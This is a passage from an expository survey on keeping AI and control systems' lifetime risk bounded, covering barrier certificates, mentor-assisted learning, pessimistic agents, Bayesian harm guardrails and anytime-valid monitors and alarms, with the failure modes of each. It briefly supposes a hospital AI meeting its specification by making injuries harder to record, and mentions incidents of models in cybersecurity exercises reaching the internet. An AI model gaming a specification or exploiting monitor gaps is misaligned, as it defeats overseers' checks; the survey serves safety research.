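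The developer from the earlier example, who thinks there is a 1% chance that a system has a hidden flaw, also has a certificate with c = 0. The certificate is the probability that the system is flawed, given its record so far. It starts at 1%, stays the same on average and jumps to 100% if the system fails.

B may rise at some steps and fall at others, for example if an agent makes changes for nine steps and a reviewer corrects them at the tenth. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes a method for this case. B may rise by up to c at any single step, as long as it doesn't rise on average over any k steps in a row. With k at 10, the values at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on form a supermartingale that starts at b. The values at steps 1, 11, 21 and so on form another, which starts on average at no more than b + c. Applying Ville's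 inequality to each of the ten sequences and adding the results gives a bound of 10b + 45c on the chance of ever failing. With b at 0.001 and c at 10^-9, that is about 1%. This is ten times as large as the bound for a true supermartingale, but it also holds over an unlimited future.

### Keeping a limit forever when noise has no limit

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) show in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* that a machine is not always bound to fail, even if it can receive an arbitrarily large random shock at any moment. Engineers often assume that random disturbances have a maximum size because failure seems inevitable without one.

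The method gives the controller two yes-or-no memories. One records whether the system has stayed within its limits so far, and the other switches on only at the first violation. The probabilities of a first violation at step 1, step 2 and so on add up to exactly the lifetime failure probability, so the controller has to keep their sum below the chosen risk limit, ε.

One example is a system that tends to return to its target strongly enough for its average squared error to shrink by a fixed proportion per step. Suppose that proportion is 10%, the error starts at 1 cm and the limit is 1 m. The starting squared error is then 1/10,000 of the squared limit. By Markov's inequality (the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level), the chance of being over the limit at step t is at most 0.9^t/10,000. Adding these bounds over all steps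 shows that the chance of ever exceeding the limit is at most 0.1%. If the squared error shrinks by an average of 10% from every state, it is a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality lowers the bound to 0.01%.

This works even if the shocks have no maximum size, but they must get weaker on average as the error shrinks or as time passes. The robot's shocks weaken as its error shrinks on the smooth floor, but not on the uneven one.

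To find a good controller, Cordiano and colleagues penalize the first violation. Their algorithm finds the policy that performs best under a given penalty, calculates its lifetime risk, raises the penalty if the risk is above the limit ε, and repeats. They prove that this leads to a single policy that respects the limit. Some earlier results guaranteed the limit only for a random mixture of policies, in which one policy could be riskier than allowed if another was safer. However, the proof appears to rely on the risk settling on one value as the penalty changes. If the algorithm kept switching between a policy slightly over the limit and one below it, only their average risk would be sure to stay within the limit. For systems with continuous states, Cordiano and colleagues also replace the exact calculation with a neural network, which introduces its own errors.

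These methods need equations for how the state changes. Nobody has such equations for an AI agent that reads emails and writes software, and its "noise" includes every new request. Requests don't become milder over time, so an agent open to the public is more like the robot on the uneven floor. A developer might still reduce c to zero by removing the dangerous actions, or by making the agent shut down permanently in a safe state before the risk adds up.

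### When the model behind the proof is wrong

All of these bounds assume that the world model and the safety specification are correct. A proof could be valid and still not apply to the physical machine. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

Suppose a developer proves that the fleet's hazard is at most 10^-12 per action but sees a 1% chance that the model or specification contains a serious error. If the proof applies, the risk of a failure during the year is at most 0.36%. If it doesn't, the proof gives no limit, and failure could be certain. The total is therefore at most

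0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0036, or about 1.4%.

A proof a thousand times stricter would lower this only to 1.0004%, and a proof of zero risk would lower it only to 1%. Halving the chance of an error would lower it more than either proof would.

The same problem arises for a single action. For the average failure probability to be at most 2 × 10^-12, the hazard in the 1% of cases where the model is wrong must be at most 10^-10. The proof cannot show that the hazard is this low. By the rule of three, showing it by testing would take 30 billion actions without a failure, or about eight years of the fleet's use, and the tests would have to cover the situations the model gets wrong. Until such tests are done, the 1% chance that the model is wrong matters far more than the 10^-12 bound.

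An error in the specification can be harder to spot than one in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute for a vague idea such as "harm" may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but not once a capable system optimises for that substitute. For example, if a hospital AI's specification forbids any rise in recorded injuries, the AI could satisfy it by making injuries harder to record.

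They suggest several ways to reduce these errors. A world model can include its own uncertainty. Where people are too complex to predict, the verifier can check the system against a set of possible human behaviours instead of one forecast. A specification can require the system to stay in conditions where the theory behind the model is known to work.

Some critics think the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out elaborate plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker for very small risks, because a model that lets an AI succeed 99.9% of the time may be good enough to make the AI dangerous but is far too inaccurate to support a bound of 10^-12. They are more convincing when they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes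 them explicit.

### How long should a guarantee last?

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to cover either an unlimited future or a fixed term, with a new verification at the end of each term. They present fixed terms as a way to make guarantees more reliable and easier to prove, but don't specify how long a term should be. One of the simpler projects they recommend is "mortal" AI hardware, which provably stops working after a set time.

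The risks of successive terms still add up, so the operator would need to divide a lifetime risk budget among them or find one certificate with c = 0. Its b would cover all the terms together, so renewing the system's permission to run wouldn't increase the bound.

Short terms are more useful against errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so a model that is accurate today may not stay accurate. Suppose that each month there is a 0.1% chance of a change in the world that invalidates the model. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such change is about 11%, so a ten-year proof could not bound the total risk below 11%. A monthly review gives the operator a chance to correct the model before the error causes harm, but it can't help if an irreversible failure happens before the review.

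For that reason, they also recommend monitoring the system as it runs for signs that the model is inaccurate, and disabling the system if any appear. Disabling it isn't always safe, so a system such as a self-driving car also needs a trustworthy backup controller that can bring it to a stop.

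## Can an agent that is still learning keep its lifetime risk bounded?

The proofs in the previous section assume a model of how the system behaves. An agent without such a model has to learn one, and the obvious way to learn what an action does is to try it. This is acceptable when mistakes can be undone, as when a robot learns to stack boxes, but not when a single command could delete the only copy of a database.

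Most theories of learning by trial and error avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was, or that someone resets it after each attempt. Without that assumption, an agent may face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way to tell which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. No learning method can solve it without outside information.

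### Why endless exploration is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that meet a demanding standard called asymptotic optimality. In every environment that a computer could simulate, the agent's expected future reward must approach the best it could still achieve from its current position. (An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, since nothing it could do there would be any better.)

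They proved that such an agent is certain to end up either destroyed or incapacitated, assuming that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. An incapacitated agent is one that no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself. This is not much better than destruction. As they point out, even a pen gives a person the capacity for self-destruction, so an agent without that capacity could do very little.

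An asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every course of action forever. Suppose it gives up on one after 1,000 attempts. Some other environment behaves exactly like the true one up to that point, but would give maximal reward forever after attempt 1,001. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. Now suppose that one of these courses of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, and that the opportunity to try it keeps coming back. The chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which falls to zero as n grows.

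This holds however far apart the attempts are, as long as they never stop. The agent could survive forever if its hazards had a finite sum, for example if it tried the dangerous action with probability 1/t² at step t. But it would then make fewer than two attempts on average and fail the standard.

This is a better argument against the standard than against learning. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he never ruled out that he was missing something wonderful.

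An agent that weighs expected gains against losses can make the same choice. In one of their examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time or may never give any. The agent initially thinks both possibilities equally likely, and trying the new action at the start raises its expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59 per step. If a trial at step 100 gives no reward, the chance that the action will ever give one is only 1 in 103, and further trials are no longer worth the reward the agent would give up.

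Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a trusted mentor, such as a surgeon for a surgical robot. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In a simulated grid where about a fifth of the cells were inescapable traps, Mentee handed over control on about 7% of its steps. It earned more reward than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps, and more than its mentor, which avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Although Mentee's exploration is safe, it can still destroy itself by misjudging an action it takes for reward, so this design does not bound its lifetime risk.

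### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, aimed to bound the chance of catastrophe itself. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who then chooses the action. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given none before, the agent's objective is the product

μ_1 × μ_2 × ... × μ_T,

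which is its chance of surviving all T steps. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. If the mentor would survive with probability 99.9% and the agent with probability 99.5%, the regret is 0.4 percentage points.

Learning theorists usually want the average regret per step to approach zero. This goal is too weak when failures are irreversible, since an agent whose extra chance of failing at step t is 1/(t + 1) would meet it and still be certain to fail eventually. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as deployments get longer, while the agent asks for help at a shrinking share of steps.

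In general, an agent that is still learning can't keep its lifetime risk bounded. For example, each input might be a random number between 0 and 1, with that range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk and the other has a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. The safe action is chosen at random for each section, so an answer about one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others.

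An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns about no more than a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it is wrong about 450,000 times. The average mistake carries a risk of 1 in 40,000, so the risks add up to about 11, and the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving. A mentor who knew the safe actions would be certain to survive.

The agent can do much better under two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn from examples. A common measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class includes a policy for every possible assignment of two actions. In the example with sections, the VC dimension grows with the number of sections. It has to be finite, and the inputs must not be too concentrated. A stricter condition covers inputs chosen by an adversary.

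The other assumption is that advice carries over to similar situations. If the agent applies the mentor's advice for one input to another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer.

Their algorithm then works as follows:

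1. Give every candidate policy a weight. Ask the mentor at random from time to time, and lower the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
2. At each step, pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight, and see what it would do.
3. Take that action if the mentor has recommended it for a similar enough input. Otherwise, ask.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity test limits the risk of each one.

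How often the agent requests help from its mentor depends on n, the number of features that describe each input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2024 algorithm makes up to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) requests over T steps. The 2025 version lowers this limit to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and its extra risk compared with the mentor is about T^(−1/(2n+2)). The share of steps at which it requests help shrinks at the same rate as the extra risk. Bringing both down to 1% takes about 100 million steps with one feature, a trillion with two and 10^44 with ten.

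The total risk falls as the planned length T grows, not as the agent ages, because an agent with a longer deployment ahead applies a stricter similarity test from the start. If there is no planned end, the operator can run the agent in phases, each twice as long as the one before. With one feature, each phase adds about 16% less risk than the last. The total risk then stays bounded, at about six times the risk of the first phase if we ignore the logarithms, but it no longer approaches zero.

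The 2025 paper also shows that any algorithm with this kind of guarantee earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor, even where mistakes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use because it has to compare a very large number of policies and needs a perfect test for unfamiliar inputs.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor but can safely decline to act. It starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs, but a bad action on unfamiliar inputs can do unlimited damage. If every input is far from the familiar ones, the agent can't do well, because a single trial might lose as much as the agent could gain over the whole deployment, and declining every time forgoes all the gains. Otherwise, it can act within a trusted region around the familiar inputs and stop acting wherever that proves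 harmful. Its average loss per step then approaches zero. But the algorithm allows some losses inside the trusted region, so it doesn't cap the chance of a first irreversible failure.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, bound an agent's lifetime risk without a measure of similarity. Their agent assigns weights to many possible models of the world and updates them by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models that together hold more than a share β of the total weight, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It asks a mentor for help when the mentor might do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

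Suppose we want the agent never to cause some event E that has not happened before, such as the release of a pathogen. The agent's models include a doomsday version of the true world, which is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, both fit the evidence equally well, so the doomsday version keeps its weight relative to the true model. As long as the doomsday version is among the models the agent considers, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent avoids it.

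The true model could lose weight through bad luck, and the doomsday version with it. But the inverse of the true model's weight is a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality limits the chance that the weight ever falls too far. If w is the doomsday version's weight at the start, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w.

Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of it in advance. But the bound covers each event separately, and it doesn't cover actions that the mentor chooses.

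The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is one in a million, a 1% lifetime bound requires β to be within 10^-8 of 1. In a common theoretical scheme, a model's starting weight halves with every extra bit in the program that describes it. If a doomsday version takes 1,000 bits, the same bound requires β to be within about 10^-303 of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which should raise the true model's weight.

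The agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor approaches zero. Neither result includes a rate of convergence, so an operator can't predict how many questions the agent will ask. The calculations are also intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the agent copies a demonstrator instead of seeking reward. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

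Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two models' probabilities, which is 60% for the first and 30% for the second, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 10% of the time. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never chooses an action that the demonstrator would never take. The chance that the true model ever drops out is at most α/w, where w is its starting weight and α sets how much weight a model needs to stay in the set. Setting α to w/100 limits that chance to 1% over the imitator's lifetime.

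The guarantee is much weaker for actions that the demonstrator takes occasionally. In the example, if the first model is correct, the second action has a total probability of 33% (30% directly, plus 30% of the 10% of cases in which the imitator asks), compared with 30% for the demonstrator alone. The action is therefore 1.1 times as likely, and these factors multiply, so after 100 similar steps a particular sequence of actions could be almost 14,000 times as likely as under the demonstrator.

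Cohen and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of any event that the demonstrator is unlikely to cause, but the bound grows with time and is very loose. With two actions, a starting weight of 1/1,000 and an α of 10^-5, the bound over a million steps is informative only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is below about 10^-16,000,000,000.

The bound on questions is also loose. The expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, which still allows infinitely many questions. With the same values, the agent could ask at every step for about 5 × 10^19 steps, or 13 billion years of the fleet's use, without violating the bound.

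The imitator did far better in a toy example. It recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, and there were about half a million possible models of the demonstrator. Over 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions, or about 4% of the clients' requests. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

### A bound on the harm from each action

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail uses many theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. It takes the highest probability given by any theory that is still plausible, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit C.

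For example, suppose an action is safe under two theories with a combined weight of 99%, but has a 20% chance of causing harm under a third theory with a weight of 1%. The weighted average chance of harm is 0.2%, but the guardrail uses 20% if the third theory is plausible enough to count.

A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more probable theories. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action at any time. This again holds because the inverse of the true theory's weight is a supermartingale. The chance of ever underestimating a risk therefore stays at or below δ, however long the agent runs.

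The risks of the permitted actions still add up. A footnote in the paper points out that if every action has a 10% chance of harm, the chance of harm within 25 steps is about 93%. With a limit of C per action, the chance of harm in T actions is at most

δ + 1 − (1 − C)^T.

To keep the fleet's yearly risk to 1%, an operator could set δ to 0.5% and use the other 0.5% for the actions, which makes C about 1.4 × 10^-12.

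Instead of using a fixed limit, an agent could deduct the guardrail's estimates from a shared risk account like those described earlier. The lifetime risk would then be at most δ plus the budget. But if even one plausible theory implies a risk of one in a million for each action, a budget of 0.5% lasts for only 5,000 actions.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten actions, in which the agent "died" if a reward was too high. When α was very small, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and it usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions. The game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. With C at 10%, even a guardrail that knew the true theory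 allowed many deaths, because the permitted risks added up.

### What the methods require

| Method | Main assumptions | What it bounds | Help needed | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking when inputs are unfamiliar | Learnable mentor policy, reliable measure of similarity | Extra chance of catastrophe over T steps, compared with the mentor | A shrinking share of steps | Impractical with many features |
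| Declining to act | Safe default, good policy for familiar inputs | Average loss per step | None | Simulations, best with few features |
| Pessimistic agent | True world among the models | Chance of ever causing a given new event | Falls towards zero at an unknown rate | Intractable except with very simple models |
| Cautious imitator | True demonstrator among the models | Chance of ever choosing an action the demonstrator never would | Falls towards zero, with a loose bound | Toy example |
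| Harm guardrail | True theory among those considered | Harm from each action, at all times at once | None | Toy example |

### Is the mentor safe enough?

A guarantee relative to a mentor keeps an agent's risk low only if the mentor's own risk is low. If a mentor who makes one fatal mistake in a billion actions made all of the fleet's decisions, the yearly risk would again be 97%, so an agent with zero regret could still be almost certain to fail. Plaut and colleagues recognise this, and think it may be better not to use AI for a high-stakes task if no nearly perfect mentor exists for it.

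Even if the agent asks for help at only 1% of its steps, the fleet's mentors would have to answer 36.5 million questions a year. At one minute per question, this would take about 300 people working full time. If one answer in a billion contained a catastrophic error, the mentors' answers alone would create a 3.6% risk of catastrophe each year. The risk could be higher because the agent asks about unfamiliar situations, where people are also more likely to make mistakes.

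Cohen and Hutter distinguish a mentor who acts safely from one who can recognise danger. An experienced engineer may never run a certain sequence of commands, yet fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it. This is a reason to have the mentor choose the action, as in these designs, rather than approve or veto the agent's choice.

### Is the true world among the hypotheses?

The pessimistic agent, the imitator and the guardrail all depend on the truth having some weight at the start. Suppose a command is harmless except on 31 December, when it destroys a company's records, and the guardrail gives weight only to theories in which the risk is the same every day. After 364 safe days, a theory that puts the daily risk at 10% has lost weight by a factor of more than 10^16 relative to a theory that the command is safe. The evidence has made the guardrail more confident in the command's safety,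 so it will probably allow the command on 31 December.

If the true theory is not among the candidates and the observations are independent, the weight moves to the theories whose overall predictions are closest to the truth. Those theories may still be badly wrong about rare harms, which have little effect on overall accuracy.

A larger set of theories is more likely to include the truth, but each theory then starts with less weight. With a billion equally likely theories instead of 1,024, a 95% guarantee requires an α of less than 5 × 10^-11. More of the alarming theories then remain plausible, so the guardrail blocks more harmless actions and needs more computation. Cohen and Hutter note that assuming the truth is included is innocuous when the set contains all computable models, but nobody can do the calculations for that set. Cohen and colleagues expect some mismatch between any computer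 model of a demonstrator and the real person.

Plaut and colleagues' method doesn't require a model of the whole world, but its measure of similarity has to reflect what makes a situation dangerous. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models were doing familiar cybersecurity exercises, except that the machines were connected to the internet. If the measure had counted the internet connection as a minor difference, an agent using the method would have treated the situation as familiar and not asked for help.

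## What does an anytime-valid guarantee add?

Operators usually keep testing an AI system while it runs, because a system that was safe last month may not be safe today. But each test can give a wrong answer, and the chance of at least one wrong answer grows over a deployment, just as the chance of at least one harmful action does. If an operator runs an independent test each day with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is over 99%.

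### Testing until the answer changes

Reusing old data slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Suppose an operator wants to know whether an update has changed the agents' average score on some measure, and it hasn't. After each batch of data, the operator tests everything collected so far at the 5% level. If the batches are equal in size and their averages follow a bell curve, the chance of wrongly finding a change at least once is 8% after two tests, 14% after five and 25% after twenty. It approaches 100% as testing continues, because the difference between the observed and true averages, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

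*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this to the 1940s, when William Feller noticed it in research on extra-sensory perception. In 1954 Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The warnings had little effect. In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

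A statement is anytime-valid if, with a stated probability, it holds at all times at once, no matter how often someone checks the data or when they stop collecting it. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value in at least 95% of experiments if the experimenter fixes the sample size in advance. By contrast, a 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after every observation, and in at least 95% of experiments all of those intervals contain the true value.

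An anytime-valid guarantee requires a wider interval. After 10,000 observations of an event that happens about half the time, the ordinary interval extends 0.98 percentage points on either side of the estimate. A standard confidence sequence, tuned to be as narrow as possible at that sample size, extends 1.5 points.

The mathematics goes back to Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed tests that examine data as they arrive but use a stopping rule chosen beforehand. Herbert Robbins and his collaborators later introduced confidence sequences and tests that don't require a stopping rule chosen in advance. According to Ramdas and colleagues, these ideas stayed in a small niche until around 2017. Since then Ramdas, Steven Howard, Peter Grünwald and others have extended them to hypotheses that cover many distributions, such as "the harm rate is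 at least p".

### Betting against a harm rate

That hypothesis makes a good first example. Suppose someone claims that a system's hazard is at least p at every step, and a sceptic bets against the claim. The sceptic starts with $1 and stakes all of it on each step being harmless. At fair odds for a hazard of exactly p, a clean step multiplies the money by

1/(1 − p),

and a harmful step leaves the sceptic with nothing.

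If the claim is true, the sceptic's money can't grow on average. The money is then an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 no matter when the sceptic stops. By Ville's inequality, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so a sceptic who reaches $20 can reject the claim at the 5% level.

After n clean steps, the sceptic has about e^(np) dollars, which reaches 20 when np is about 3. Rejecting the claim therefore takes 3/p clean steps, the same as under the rule of three, but the sceptic may look after every step. Repeated looks don't raise the chance of rejecting a true claim here, because that happens only if the first 3/p steps are all clean.

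The guarantee doesn't require the steps to be independent or the hazard to be constant. With 95% confidence, for every t at once, if the first t steps have no failures, the average hazard over those steps was below 3/t. This bound covers only the steps already taken, so it doesn't rule out a higher hazard later.

### Bets that survive a failure

A sceptic who stakes everything can never recover from a single harmful step. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it. The sceptic can instead stake only a fraction f of the money each time. A clean step then multiplies the money by 1 + fp/(1 − p), and a harmful step multiplies it by 1 − f.

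The table shows how many steps it takes to reject a harm rate of p at the 5% level, for small p. In the last row, the sceptic splits the initial $1 in half and uses a different strategy for each half.

| Share staked at each step | No harm | One harm | Two harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.0/p | never | never |
| 90% | 3.3/p | 5.9/p | 8.4/p |
| Half | 6.0/p | 7.4/p | 8.8/p |
| Everything with one half, half with the other | 3.5/p | 8.8/p | 10.2/p |

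The best share to stake depends on the true rate. If the true rate is a tenth of p, staking 90% makes the money grow fastest in the long run. A sceptic who doesn't know the true rate can split the money among several strategies, as in the last row, or adjust the stake as data arrive. Both are legitimate as long as the sceptic sets each stake before seeing the outcome.

Cautious bets are useful for failures that an operator can repair or that a safeguard has blocked. They don't help with an irreversible failure.

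### A true statement about risk does not prevent harm

An anytime-valid guarantee limits the chance that a monitor's statements about risk will ever be false, but it doesn't limit the chance that harm will ever happen. Suppose each of the fleet's actions has a 0.9 in a billion chance of causing harm, and the monitor reports that this chance is below one in a billion. The monitor is correct, but the fleet still has a 96% chance of causing harm within a year.

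Gathering the evidence can also cause the harm. If the hazard really is one in a billion per action, an operator who tries to collect the 3 billion clean actions needed to reject that rate in live use has a 95% chance of causing harm before the test is over. The test still avoids a false certificate 95% of the time, as promised, but only because the harm occurs in those cases.

Alarms have a similar problem, because the usual guarantee only limits how often an alarm sounds when nothing is wrong. An alarm that never sounds meets that guarantee. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), for example, proposes an alarm for AI agents that an operator can check after every tool call. The alarm can stop the agent, hand the task to a person or make the agent look up its information again. The paper's theorem limits the probability of a false alarm but doesn't limit the probability of harm before a true alarm.

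### How quickly must an alarm sound?

An alarm can reduce lifetime risk if warning signs come before the harm, the evidence builds up in time, and stopping is safe. Someone also has to act on the alarm. Banerjee and Raju note that the recent monitors they reviewed track risk without adjusting the system in response.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a fleet's actions is a near miss, such as when a permission check blocks an attempt to delete a database, and a fault raises this to 1 in 100. The operator bets in the way that best distinguishes these two rates and sounds the alarm when the evidence reaches 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. If the test starts when the fault does, the alarm takes at least 330 actions on average, or about three seconds of the fleet's work.

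Whether that is fast enough depends on the hazard before the alarm. If the fault raises the hazard to 1 in a million per action, the chance of harm before the alarm is about 0.04%. If it raises the hazard to 1 in 100 per action, harm will usually come first. If the fault causes harm without any near misses, the alarm is useless.

A long safe record can make the alarm much slower. While near misses are rare, the operator keeps losing these bets, so the evidence shrinks. After 10,000 normal actions, the evidence has typically shrunk so much that the alarm would need more than 5,000 actions to detect the fault, instead of 330.

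One remedy is to start a new test every 1,000 actions while the old ones continue. To keep the total chance of a false alarm within 1% forever, the operator can give the jth test a share of 6/(π²j²) of that 1%, as in the schedules for dividing a risk budget. The thousandth test must then reach evidence of about 160 million, instead of 100, to raise an alarm. Since evidence grows exponentially once something is wrong, reaching that level takes only about 1,350 actions.

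Small changes take longest to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds, for one such method, that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the change raises a model's average loss. A small rise in risk does less damage per step, but the damage can still add up during a long delay.

### Limiting the failure rate of released answers

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies e-processes to specialised language models that their owners keep training while the models are in use. In its main example, a hospital runs a medical assistant under a contract that allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses, drug conflicts and citations.

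The model answers each question five times, and the agreement among its answers is the confidence score. For each of 15 possible cut-offs for releasing an answer, the method tests the hypothesis that the cut-off is unsafe, meaning that the answers it would release fail at or above the contractual rate. With a 5% limit and the largest stake allowed, each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.026 and each failure halves it, so certifying a cut-off takes about 200 passes even without a failure. The system uses the most permissive cut-off certified so far and withholds every answer until it has certified one.

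Khosravi and Huo prove two results for an error allowance δ, which they set at 10%. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method never certifies a cut-off before that cut-off is safe. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of failures among released answers stays below the limit plus a margin at all times. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of released answers. Both results assume that a safe cut-off stays safe, or nearly so, between resets.

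The method controls false certification and an average failure rate, but not the total harm over a deployment. With a limit of 5%, a hospital that releases 10,000 answers may release 500 that fail the check. The guarantee doesn't cover any harm that the check doesn't look for.

If the check is quick enough to run before an answer is released, the hospital could withhold every answer that fails. The method is more useful when the check finishes only after release.

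In tests on eight sets of questions, the method stayed within its failure limit in all 480 simulated streams. On medical licensing questions, the model alone failed 31.5% of the time. With a 20% limit, the method released 39% of the answers, and 11.4% of those failed. Five simpler methods that adjust as they go, or use rules of thumb, broke the limit in all ten runs on every set. In another 100 runs, the model kept training between batches of questions, and the method again stayed within the limit and released at least half of the answers.

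These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The streams repeat the same questions in shuffled order, so the 100 runs are far from 100 independent deployments. Khosravi and Huo also count violations only after the first 500 released answers, although they justify the method partly by the danger of an early cluster of failures. In the live test on mathematics problems, they count a violation only if the failure rate exceeds the limit plus the margin. The limit was 40%, and the worst run counted as a success even though its failure rate reached 57.7% after the first 500 releases.

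In additional tests with 16 deliberately difficult orderings of the questions, the method never broke the limit, but in nine of them it released nothing.

### Checking a robot's safety certificate

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a monitor to test a different hypothesis, that the value of a barrier certificate doesn't rise on average. As explained earlier, a certificate with this property limits the chance that a machine ever becomes unsafe. The test is needed because a certificate that a neural network has learned from data may be wrong, or may stop being right when conditions change.

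At each step, it multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ × (change in the barrier value),

where λ is the size of the bet. The monitor chooses λ before seeing the change and keeps it small enough that the evidence can never become negative. It bets more when the barrier value has recently been rising steadily, and nothing when it has been falling. This keeps a safe stretch from using up the evidence, which is what slowed the alarm in the near-miss example.

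If the certificate is valid, the probability of an alarm during one episode is at most α. The theorem doesn't limit how late the alarm can come if the certificate is invalid, which is when an operator needs it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor tests for evidence against the certificate and doesn't predict every unsafe event. It controls false alarms, but not the average failure rate or lifetime harm.

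An alarm can correctly signal that a certificate is no longer valid even when there is no harm to prevent. In one of their simulations, disturbing the system made its certificate invalid, and the alarm sounded in 47% of a million runs. The system stayed in its safe region in every run.

In another system with an invalid certificate, 43% of runs became unsafe. Stopping at the alarm lowered this to 23%. With valid certificates and a 5% limit, the alarm sounded in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting point.

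The most realistic test used a simulated robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Cao and colleagues introduced six kinds of fault, such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand, and ran the arm 180 times. When the alarm sounded, the arm stopped and locked its brakes. They tried three alarm thresholds: a constant one that required evidence of 10 throughout, a patient one that started much higher and fell to 10 by the end of the run, and an impatient one that started at about 3.7 and rose to 10.

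| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the safe area |
|---|---|---|
| No stopping | none needed | 83 of 180 |
| Patient | 10% | 65 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 |
| Impatient | 27% | 19 |

The fewest unsafe runs came with the weakest guarantee against false alarms, so an operator who chose a monitor only for the strength of its guarantee would get more unsafe runs. In practice, even the impatient threshold caused no alarms in 30 runs without a fault. Most of the remaining unsafe runs became unsafe too quickly for it to trigger an alarm in time. In some, the arm left the safe area within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

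The arm rarely completed its task under these faults, and stopping lowered the number of completed runs from 12 to 10. Correcting its commands with data from other faulty runs helped much more than stopping, with 101 completed tasks and only one unsafe run.

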